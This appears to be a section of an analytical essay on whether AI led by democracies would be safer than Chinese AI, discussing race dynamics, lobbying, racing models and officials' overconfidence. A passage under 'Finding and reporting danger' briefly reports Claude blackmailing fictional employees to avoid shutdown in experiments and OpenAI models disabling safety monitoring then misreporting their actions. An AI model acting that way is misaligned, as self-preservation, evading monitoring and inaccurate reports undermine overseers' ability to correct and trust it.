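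The full argument has seven premises. Three concern misuse risk:

1. Elections, courts and a free press limit what a democratic government can do with AI.
2. The Chinese government lacks these limits and already uses AI for repression.
3. The country that leads in AI will have great power over other countries.

The other four concern accident risk:

4. In an open society, employees and outsiders can report dangers, and someone can act on the reports.
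5. American companies publish more safety work than Chinese companies, and this reflects greater care.
6. A secure American lead would leave time for caution.
7. A secure lead would help the United States persuade China to accept safety rules.

A premise might show that AI led by democracies would be safer for everyone, safer only for their own citizens, or just less bad than AI led by China. All three conclusions are weaker than the asymmetric AI belief, because AI could be safer than a rival's without being benign.

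### Limits on what governments can do

Dictators depend on soldiers, police and informers, some of whom refuse to carry out cruel orders. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argues that AI could do their work without refusing. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, in western China, where security agencies use facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring against ethnic minorities. This is the best-supported of the seven premises because it describes what the Chinese government has already done. It still assumes that the government will want to use more capable systems in the same way, which seems likely.

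The premise about democracies is less certain, because AI could also weaken the limits on their governments. Amodei warns that because AI tools need so few people to run them, a democratic government could use them to get around its safeguards, which he says are already eroding in some democracies. He thinks the American government could probably record every conversation people have in public without violating the constitution. Until recently it could not have sorted through so much speech, but AI could transcribe it all and work out who was disloyal.

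*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) proposes new laws that would ban fully autonomous weapons domestically, stop the government from buying Americans' data in bulk for surveillance, and give anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's. If the United States needs these laws, its existing institutions don't yet limit misuse as much as the argument requires.

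Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power, but he puts democracies that are competitive in AI second and AI companies like his own fourth. These concessions separate his view from simple national pride. Anthropic's *2028* paper has much less about abuse by democratic governments, so a reader of that paper alone could more easily take the argument for patriotism. Anthropic would also profit from the policies it recommends there, such as keeping advanced chips from its Chinese competitors, so its evidence deserves careful checking.

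Limits on democratic governments mostly make AI safer for their own citizens. Foreigners can't vote a president out, and Amodei's proposed weapons ban covers only domestic use, because he sees a legitimate need for such weapons against foreign enemies.

An American lead would also do little for people in China, who have the most to fear from their government's use of AI. Even in Anthropic's favourable scenario, China gets AI comparable to America's 2028 models by 2029 or 2030. Aschenbrenner would even promise China's rulers noninterference if they accepted safety rules. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, an article about an essay Amodei published in October 2024, describes a more hopeful plan, in which AI would help Chinese citizens get past censorship and build a democratic movement. But by 2026 Amodei thought AI-enabled totalitarianism might be the default outcome within China.

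### Power over other countries

Which country leads in AI matters more if the lead gives it great power over others. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition, whose military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, lost 292 people and killed between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis. He expects AI to do decades of military research in a few years, and thinks the leader might be able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

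This prediction holds only if a country can turn better AI models into better weapons before its rivals can respond. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, asks in *The Race to What?* (2026) how a marginal advantage in AI models becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering. Anthropic describes a danger that requires only a short lead and no superintelligence. In April 2026 it gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

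The more decisive a country's lead in AI would be, the more people elsewhere have to fear, whichever country it is. Someone in Brazil or India has no vote in the United States and no guarantee that an American president would use overwhelming power well. At most, the premise implies that American dominance would be less bad for them than Chinese dominance. They might reasonably agree, because American voters and courts at least sometimes restrain a president, but they would also want to know how democracies have treated other countries.

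Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips, economic benefits and military protection. Other countries could join if they met its standards, including rejecting AI-powered repression and having safeguards against abuse at home. If this worked, it would make AI safer for people in every member country. The standards concern conduct rather than nationality, so the United States could in principle fail them. But a coalition that depended on American chips and weapons would find it hard to expel the United States.

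### Finding and reporting danger

A warning prevents an accident only if someone notices the danger, dares to report it, convinces other people and reaches somebody able and willing to act. Suppose each step has a 70 percent chance of success. All four then succeed 24 percent of the time. If fear of punishment reduces the chance that anyone reports the danger to 20 percent, the chance of preventing the accident falls to 7 percent. In this example, openness more than triples the chance of preventing an accident, but even with openness the accident still happens about three times in four.

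Anthropic's paper barely makes this argument, though the argument fits Aschenbrenner's faith in correcting mistakes. On its policy page, Anthropic says that AI companies shouldn't be the only ones to decide whether their systems are safe, and supports state laws that make them disclose more. Amodei describes public concern as democratic accountability working as it should, and rejects the idea that AI just needs better marketing.

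American companies have disclosed some alarming results. Amodei reports that in experiments, Anthropic's model Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its shutdown button. *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, says OpenAI disclosed two incidents from October 2026 in which its models wrongly switched off safety alerts and monitoring while helping to repair systems, then gave answers that didn't match what they had done. These disclosures support the premise that American companies report danger, but they also show that the risk of accidents in the United States is not low.

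The weakest step in the United States may be getting someone to act on a warning. After Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Trump attributed such warnings to unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026), Gold contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI as it is with the position of even China's leader, Xi Jinping. A dictator who believed a warning could perhaps stop a dangerous project faster than a democracy, but he would be less likely to hear the warning. Openness therefore makes AI safer only if learning of dangers earlier leads to action often enough to outweigh the slower response. If it does, everyone would benefit, since an AI system that escaped its makers' control would endanger other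 countries too.

There is firmer evidence that American companies are more careful, but it's harder to attribute that care to democracy. Anthropic reports that as of 2025 only three of 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results, and that none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cites tests in which Chinese models complied with dangerous requests much more often than American ones.

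Anthropic gives no matching count for American companies, and Amodei says that some AI companies have been disturbingly negligent about sexualised images of children. The tests of dangerous requests also measure whether criminals could misuse a model more than whether its makers could control it. Such misuse could still hurt people anywhere, especially since Chinese companies often release models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

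American companies might also publish more because they are richer, or because business customers expect it. If so, a Chinese company that became as rich might publish just as much, and an American company under enough pressure might stop. Comparing AI companies in other democracies with Chinese companies that have similar resources could test this. If democracy is the cause, the companies in democracies should publish more. If the difference reflects lasting care about safety, an American lead would reduce accident risk for everyone.

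### Time for caution

Aschenbrenner thinks developers may have to slow down at critical moments, for example by delaying for six months to check that they can control a new system. The United States could do this with a two-year lead and still be 18 months ahead, but with a two-month lead it would fall four months behind. Amodei similarly wants to deny China chips so that democracies gain a buffer they can use to build AI more carefully.

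The United States' lead over China is still shorter than two years. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American models were at least several months ahead, and thought a lead of 12 to 24 months was possible if the government closed loopholes in its export controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. In June, David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", put the lead at six to nine months (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

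Even a long lead makes AI safer only if those ahead use some of it for safety, and many Americans who want to win the race seem reluctant to do so. Sacks warned that the United States could lose its lead through overregulation. When a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down, he said he wanted to keep the country ahead because "whoever wins AI wins".

American companies also compete with each other. If OpenAI is three months behind Anthropic, Anthropic can delay for only three months before it loses first place, however far behind China is. Amodei recognises this and wants laws that would bind all the companies, but he says American policymakers have largely rejected even modest proposals. According to Huxiu, The Information reported that Altman told OpenAI's staff in October 2026 that the company couldn't afford to fall behind its competitors while waiting for everyone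 to agree.

Some supporters of an American lead have started to give up part of it for safety. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and to protect it from theft. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). Anthropic's delay is better evidence of willingness to give up some of the lead than OpenAI's proposal, because it takes time away from the company's own development. But six weeks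 is a small part of even a six-month lead, and one company's delay does not slow the others.

A government may also be afraid to use its lead because it can't be sure how big the lead is. If American officials think they are 12 months ahead but their lead might be only four, a six-month delay could put China in front. Aschenbrenner thinks being only months behind could mean permanent defeat, and a president who agreed with him might not risk the delay.

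Trying to stay ahead could make the world less safe overall. Suppose that if the United States held back and China led, there would be a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic accident and, if no accident happened, a 30 percent chance of catastrophic misuse. The total risk would be 37 percent. If American leadership lowered that chance of misuse to 10 percent, racing to stay ahead would be safer only if it kept the accident risk below 30 percent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but someone can believe democracies are much less likely to misuse AI and still think racing is a mistake. Amodei accepts that building AI carefully is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian countries.

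### Bargaining from a lead

Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. Aschenbrenner considers a treaty between equals fanciful, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. He would wait until the United States was clearly going to win, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of noninterference if it accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. If China agreed and both countries kept to the rules, people everywhere would be safer from accidents.

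China's leaders would have to believe the promise, and Fearon's point that a rising rival can't credibly promise restraint suggests they might not. China might instead attack while it still could, and Aschenbrenner himself expects a strong temptation to strike first.

The history of nuclear weapons, which Aschenbrenner cites as a precedent, is less encouraging than he suggests. When the United States was the only nuclear power, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The two countries cooperated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, but by then both had large arsenals. A lead may therefore help more in negotiating with weaker countries than with the main rival.

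Altman's statements on international rules have also changed. In a 2024 op-ed, he wrote that the world had to choose between authoritarian AI and AI led by the United States and its allies, with "no third option" (reported in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*). By October 2026, according to Huxiu, he favoured an international regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Such a regulator could check American companies as well as Chinese ones, so the safety of AI would depend less on which country was ahead.

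## The case that the belief in one's own nation's AI is a bias

Some critics of the asymmetric AI belief say that believers have never examined it, and others say that it serves believers' commercial or political interests. Some think that believers confuse a country's character with its ability to control a machine, and some object that believers ignore people who live in neither the United States nor China. Most of these critics write about Americans, because American companies have published the fullest arguments for the belief, but their complaints could apply equally to Chinese officials who call their own country's AI a force for good.

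### Whether believers have examined it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied to Anthropic's *2028* paper in his newsletter, ChinAI, about two weeks after the paper appeared. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* lists seven assumptions he considers unfounded.

| Assumption Ding finds in Anthropic's paper | His reply |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI will arrive by about 2028, so only the next two years matter | In January 2025 Amodei expected it in 2026 or 2027, and people have been calling it two years away since 2017 |
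| Armies could put new AI capabilities to use within weeks | More than ten earlier general-purpose technologies spread slowly, and electricity took decades to change armies |
| If Chinese models are as good as American ones, China will make better use of them | Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate |
| Either democratic or authoritarian AI will prevail | The two industries are entangled: Perplexity, an American company, offers its subscribers a Chinese model |
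| The Chinese government would have had first access to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos | Possibly, but China's rules on reporting software flaws are ambiguous |
| Chinese companies depend on illicitly copying American models | Anthropic, which settled a book piracy case for $1.5 billion, is a poor messenger, and its broad language could hurt American developers |
| A close race discourages responsible development | A large American lead may not be safer, and chip controls make cooperation on safety harder |

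These replies vary in strength. A forecast that slips by a year or two may still be roughly right, and AI's progress in 2026 has made short timelines seem much more plausible. One reader objected that Ding hardly considers that AI might rapidly improve itself. Ding also questions whether Anthropic is entitled to complain about copying, but that doesn't show the complaint is false. His evidence on slow adoption is stronger, and it weakens the claim that a short lead in AI would give a country power over others.

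Most of Ding's points, if correct, would show that it matters less which country leads. Only his last reply deals directly with whether an American lead would make AI safer.

Ding defines dogmatism as "unfounded confidence in asserted opinions not based in fact", which is close to what Moore and Healy call overprecision. Waytz and colleagues found that partisans who were paid for accuracy judged their opponents more kindly, which gives the charge of dogmatism some support, but these were ordinary voters answering a survey. The charge fits a slogan such as "superhero" against "supervillain" much better than it fits Amodei, who has considered how democracies and AI companies might abuse AI, or Aschenbrenner, who explains why he trusts democracies to correct their mistakes.

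### Who gains from the belief

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the researcher Kristy Loke argue in their Wire China article *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* that American companies are mainly racing each other. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as people. They say the companies use the threat of Chinese AGI to lobby against regulation.

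One of his co-authors on a later paper gives examples in the Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its case for looser copyright rules on training data.

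Companies' ideas of how to beat China also tend to suit their own businesses. Anthropic wants to deny advanced chips to its Chinese competitors, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world.

The psychological research does little to support this charge, because the work on positive illusions and collective narcissism concerns how people see themselves and their groups, not how money affects what they say. Fearon's point that governments have reasons to exaggerate explains the lobbying more simply, and a lobbyist who knowingly exaggerates a threat isn't biased. Rendall and colleagues, drawing on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work, suspect that some promoters of the race believe in it and others inflate the threat on purpose. Johnson's theory that people bluff better when they believe the bluff would make sincere belief unsurprising, but he was explaining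 fights, not lobbying.

A self-serving belief can also be correct. Companies that make smoke alarms profit from the belief that house fires are dangerous, and house fires are dangerous. Because the companies profit, their claims are poor evidence of the danger. Claims that Chinese AI is dangerous are also poor evidence when they come from those who benefit from that belief, so people have to judge the danger from other evidence, such as China's use of AI in Xinjiang.

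Interests don't always predict what people publish, either. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, yet its article names Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as a key promoter of the race. Amodei also supports laws that would restrict his company.

### National character and control of a machine

If Americans infer from their country's freedom that their AI will be controllable, they are treating evidence about misuse as evidence about accidents.

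*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a 2025 LessWrong post, asks whether anyone has justified the assumption that AGI built by the US government would be better than AGI built by the Chinese Communist Party. The writer, who is neither American nor Chinese, also asks what it would mean for a machine to be aligned with "Democracy" or "the American Constitution".

The best answers explain how a country's institutions, rather than its national character, could affect accident risk. One is that China's censorship would make the world less likely to hear of reckless behaviour or early warnings of danger. Another is that America has a much larger community working on the control of very advanced AI, including independent organisations that test models and employees who have resigned over safety, and a country where many people are discussing a problem may be more likely to solve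 it. One commenter replied that leading AI companies publish little wherever they are.

Another commenter doubted that we can learn much about superintelligence from political systems. Neither America's constitution nor China's party rules were written for a world containing something far more powerful than any government, so the culture and psychology of the people who build it might matter more. This undermines confidence in both countries' AI, but it doesn't show that the two would be equally dangerous, because the institutions would still affect how carefully people worked before the system became so powerful.

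Some critics go further and argue that a ruling party intent on keeping power may be quicker to stop a runaway system, because a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten that power. The Chinese government already supervises its AI companies closely, while an American government might be reluctant to interfere with private business until the public demanded it. On this view, people have more reason to trust China's leaders to prevent this kind of accident if they think those leaders care only about power.

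The argument is a useful corrective because it shows that a bad motive can sometimes produce caution. But wanting to stop a system is not enough if officials are afraid to report problems with it. The leaders might also take more risks if they thought America was about to overtake them, and the same desire for power would make them more likely to misuse an AI system that obeyed them. So Americans may overestimate the risk of accidents under these leaders while being right about the risk of misuse.

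Psychology partly supports the charge about national character. The fundamental attribution error could lead Americans to blame China's character for any danger from its AI and overlook the pressures that could make companies careless in any country. However, the experiments that Kahneman and Renshon cite concerned judgements about people, not about the behaviour of machines.

### People who live in neither country

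About four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. When an American official calls American AI benign, those people may reasonably ask whom it would benefit.

The replies to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* still give several reasons to prefer American AI. One commenter said that "America First" is controversial among American intellectuals, while people he had met in China were puzzled that a country might have any other policy. Another pointed out that Americans have ancestors from almost everywhere, and that many Americans feel warmly towards those countries. Someone who hoped AI would reduce inequality preferred China, but another commenter replied that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism".

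A non-American in the discussion agreed that Americans would be better off if America won, but was not convinced that Trump cared more about the rest of the world than China's leaders did. The commenter thought the best argument for America was that Trump would be gone in less than four years. That argument depends on elections still working after a government acquires superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home.

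Outsiders may most want a winner that leaves them alone. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators learned from running 43 games in which players acted as governments and AI companies. Over nearly four years, the facilitators became more accepting of China "winning", especially when an agreement guaranteed the autonomy of Western states. They also found that the players representing China were generally more consistent about reducing risk, while American elections disrupted long-term plans. The games show how players imagine China would act, which may be very different from how China would actually act.

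Psychology supports this charge more strongly than the others, with evidence on collective narcissism and on people's readiness to favour their own group. But research can't show that a government ought to care as much about foreigners as about its own citizens. The mistake is to conclude that an AI is good for everyone because it is good for one's own country, without asking anyone else.

### When racing looks sensible

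The belief matters most when it persuades a country to race. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government thinks the chance of disaster is 0.05 if its own country builds superintelligence first and 0.50 if its rival does. If neither country races, each has a 0.5 chance of being first. If only one races, its chance of being first rises to 0.8, but its haste adds 0.10 to the risk of disaster, whichever country wins.

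If neither country races, the government puts the risk at 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.275. If it races alone, the risk is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.24, so racing looks right. But for a government that put the two chances of disaster at 0.20 and 0.30 instead of 0.05 and 0.50, racing alone would appear to raise the risk from 0.25 to 0.32.

The rival can do the same calculation. The table adds the cases in which the rival races, assuming that two racers add no more risk than one.

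| Believed chance of disaster | Neither races | Only we race | Only they race | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 if we are first, 0.50 if they are | 0.275 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.375 |
| 0.20 if we are first, 0.30 if they are | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

If both governments think their own AI is far safer, as in the top row, both race. Each then has the same even chance of being first as if neither had raced, but by its own estimate the risk rises from 0.275 to 0.375. At most one of them can be right about whose AI is safer, and the race adds 0.10 to the risk whichever it is.

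The top row has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and the bottom row has those of Plous's perceptual dilemma. Convincing evidence of the rival's restraint would therefore stop only a government with the milder beliefs.

A government can also reach the wrong answer without misjudging its rival. Suppose the rival's AI would bring a 0.50 chance of disaster, but the risk at home is 0.20, not 0.05. Racing alone then gives a risk of 0.36, slightly worse than the 0.35 if both sides show restraint. In this example, racing alone is worthwhile only if the rival's AI is more dangerous by at least 33 percentage points. A government that overrates its own safety can believe the difference is that large when it is not.

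The calculation also depends on whether the rival is trying to win. If America would be first 80 percent of the time anyway, and racing raised this only to 90 percent, even a government with the stronger beliefs would put the risk higher with a race (0.195) than without one (0.14). In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that the American motive for a superintelligence project depends on the assumption that rivals are racing to build it too.

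Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think this assumption is false because China's leaders have not made AGI a national priority and show no sign of funding a Manhattan Project for it. According to Transformer, the Chinese government's most comprehensive AI plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state AGI project would need. Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI company, had raised about $2 billion by the time of the article, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

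This is good evidence about China's public policy, but it can't rule out a secret project, and the heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. China could also change course. Rendall and colleagues think it may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way, in which case the belief in a race would help cause one.

The simple calculation probably overstates how much depends on being first. One person answering the LessWrong question points out that people rarely choose between American AGI and Chinese AGI. More often, they can influence only whether China gets it 3 to 6 or 6 to 12 months after America. A piece in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, similarly objects that military AI has no finish line and that rivals rapidly copy one another's advances. If both countries will soon have superintelligence, getting it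 first does less to prevent the disaster each fears from the other's AI.

### When more information raises the danger

The 0.10 that racing adds to the risk in the calculation is an assumption. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model how competition leads developers to take risks. Each team's capability is set at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

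A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's working AI would be as bad as a disaster. The model therefore represents the belief that a rival would do great harm with AI as high enmity.

Suppose there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose complete safety. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by 0.005. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it would now have a 0.01 chance of causing a disaster. This lowers its chance of winning without a disaster by the same 0.005, so it gains nothing by taking the risk.

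If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team cuts safety to make up for its weakness. In this example, a team's best safety level is half its capability. The stronger team still wins, and the average chance of disaster is 0.33.

If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team chooses a safety level equal to its lead, up to a lead of 1. With a lead of 0.25, it chooses a safety level of 0.25, because the weaker team could overtake a more careful leader by taking no precautions. With a lead of 1 or more, it can be completely safe. The average chance of disaster rises to 0.42.

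The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams under other conditions, calculated from the model's formulas. When *μ* is low, cutting corners affects who wins more than skill does.

| Maximum capability (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
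| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives. But knowing both capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own if enmity and *μ* are both low, as in the bottom row. A team with moderate enmity is less willing to risk disaster to overtake its rival, so a leading team that knows how far ahead it is can take more precautions.

Ding cites this model when he doubts that a large American lead would be safer, but the passage he quotes is about the number of teams. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters enough, adding teams can reduce the danger, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. The model supports Anthropic on the size of the lead, since a larger lead makes the winner safer when capabilities are public.

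The model also supports Anthropic's critics, because greater enmity never reduces the danger and usually increases it. With *μ* at 2 and both capabilities known, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 0.42 to 0.23. Fear of a rival's AI can therefore make an accident more likely even when the fear is justified. Rivals who prove to each other that they are close behind could both end up neglecting safety, whereas proof that they would not use AI for conquest would reduce enmity and make both more careful.

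Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. A team that overrated its own safety would see less danger in skipping precautions, and would probably skip more of them than the model predicts.

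## Whether national security officials share these biases

Most participants in the experiments on overconfidence, national pride and images of the enemy were students or members of the public. National security officials might do better, because they study foreign affairs for a living, their mistakes can get people killed, and colleagues check much of their work. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* tested how well these officials judge uncertainty. Their quick judgements were about as overconfident as other people's, but the forecasts in intelligence reports have a better record.

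### How sure officials are

Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were studying at the US National War College, the Canadian Forces College, the NATO Defense College or the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. About three-quarters were serving military officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and other parts of government. In most classes, more than 90 percent of students took part, which is rare in surveys of elites.

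Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, and together they made 63,130 judgements. Friedman could check most of the statements immediately, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, for example that Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

When officials put the chance that a statement was true at 90 percent, it was true only 57 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, answering 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen classes were overconfident, as were men and women, soldiers and civilians, and Americans and non-Americans.

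The table compares the officials with two other groups. The online workers were 775 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who took the same survey as one War College class. The Good Judgment Project participants were members of the public recruited to forecast world events.

| Stated chance | True for officials | True for online workers | True for Good Judgment forecasters |
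|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 55 percent | 55 percent | 75 percent |
| 95 percent | 62 percent | 55 percent | 85 percent |

The online workers are the fairer comparison, because the Good Judgment forecasters answered different questions. In *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*, an article from Dartmouth, his university, Friedman says he has found similar overconfidence in undergraduates, master's students and financial professionals.

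Friedman also gave each official a *Brier score*, which is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. An answer of 75 percent scores (1 − 0.75)², or 0.0625, if the statement is true, and 0.75², or 0.5625, if it is false. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25.

The average official scored 0.280, and 68 percent scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 percent every time. They did know something, because the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence outweighed this advantage. An official who gives 90 percent to statements of which 57 percent are true gets an average score of 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81, or 0.354. Answering 57 percent would have scored 0.245.

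This is overprecision in Moore and Healy's terms, and it doesn't consistently favor an official's own country. An official can be too sure that NATO is ahead or too sure that it is behind. But overprecision makes any difference between two countries look larger. When the officials gave statements a 10 percent chance of being true, 32 percent of them were. If they judged AI as badly, they might put the chance of disaster at 10 percent with their own country's AI and 90 percent with a rival's when the evidence supported 32 and 57. In the earlier calculation, racing alone made sense only if the rival's AI was more dangerous by at least 33 percentage points. The evidence here supports a difference of 25 points, which is too small to justify racing, but the officials would see a difference of 80.

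### Agreeing with whatever is asked

Friedman also found that officials were too ready to believe the statements he put to them. Their 90 percent answers were too high by 33 points, while their 10 percent answers were too low by only 22. To check that his choice of statements hadn't caused this, he asked some questions in two opposite forms. Half the officials estimated the chance that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more.

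The average answers to two such questions should add up to 100 percent, or slightly less if a tie is possible. Across 280 questions, the sum averaged 110 percent and was above 100 percent for 244. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or that they tend to agree with statements they are asked about.

The same fault could make officials overrate both their own strength and foreign threats. If a president asks how likely an invasion is to succeed, or how likely a rival is to be building a secret weapon, the answer will tend to be too high. Friedman proposes this fault as a common cause of mutual optimism and exaggerated threats, which scholars usually study separately.

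Suppose two evenly matched countries each ask their officials how likely their own side would be to win a war, and both get the answer 55 percent. The estimates add up to 110 percent, so the countries are mutually optimistic even though neither estimate comes from vanity. By Fearon's reasoning, this would rule out a peaceful bargain only if the combined costs of war were less than a tenth of the prize, so an error of this size would seldom cause a war by itself.

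Friedman's example of an exaggerated threat is Iraq in 2002. American analysts concluded that Saddam Hussein was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman thinks the analysts' focus on whether Iraq was building nuclear weapons may have hurt their judgment. He recommends estimating the chances of several explanations together, in this case centrifuges, rockets and other uses. Similarly, people who overestimated Adivigan's role in the history of Oloram stopped doing so once they had to rate all five territories.

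Friedman did not study whether officials lean towards their own country's AI, but paired questions could also test this. A researcher could ask half of a group of American officials how likely it is that American AI will cause fewer serious accidents than Chinese AI over the next decade, and ask the other half how likely the reverse is. If the average answers were 65 and 45 percent, they would add up to 110 percent, and the extra 10 points would come from a tendency to agree with the question. Taking 5 points off each answer would leave 60 percent for American AI and 40 percent for Chinese AI.

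The 60 percent estimate might be a fair reading of the evidence. It would look more like bias if Chinese officials also gave their own country's AI 60 percent. Friedman's study included no Chinese or Russian officials, and he says it is impossible to know whether his findings apply to states such as China.

### Two minutes of training

Before the survey, Friedman showed 689 randomly chosen officials a short explanation of how earlier classes had done. It included a graph of those classes' overconfidence and a note that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. The officials spent an average of two minutes on it. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 officials who had not seen it.

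This is a large improvement for two minutes' work. It closed about 40 percent of the gap between the untrained officials' average score and the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time, but the trained officials still scored worse than that on average. Friedman attributes 91 percent of the improvement to more cautious answers, so the training made officials less sure without teaching them anything about other countries. He surveyed each class only once, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted. The same advice would worsen the scores of anyone already too cautious.

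The training that intelligence analysts normally receive has less evidence behind it. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that prominent insiders based the training methods on their own intuitions and that agencies adopted them without systematic testing. They also suspect that some of these methods make analysis worse.

Stating probabilities as numbers is another possible remedy, since a vague word such as "likely" can hide how sure an official is. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, ran survey experiments with national security professionals. People who had to estimate probabilities as numbers, as advisers would, became more overconfident, especially if they were poor at the task, but people who received numerical estimates from others, as decision makers would,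 became less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information.

National security officials are also overconfident when they express their certainty in words instead of numbers. In the 2025 study, some officials answered with the terms that American intelligence agencies use, and 32 percent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

### Forecasts that somebody checks

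Friedman says the officials he surveyed naturally put less effort into their answers than into real decisions. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 1,514 forecasts from real intelligence reports. Fifteen analysts in the Canadian government's intelligence assessment unit wrote the forecasts between 2005 and 2011, mostly alone at first, and gave each a numerical probability in the internal version of the report. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two unnamed countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

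These analysts were very accurate, with forecasts on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases and a Brier score of 0.074. Their main fault was underconfidence, the reverse of what Friedman found. Mandel and Barnes calculated that the forecasts would have been better calibrated if the analysts had said 90 percent instead of 75 percent, and 10 percent instead of 25 percent. The analysts were even more cautious when a forecast was difficult or important to policymakers, although people are usually more overconfident on difficult questions.

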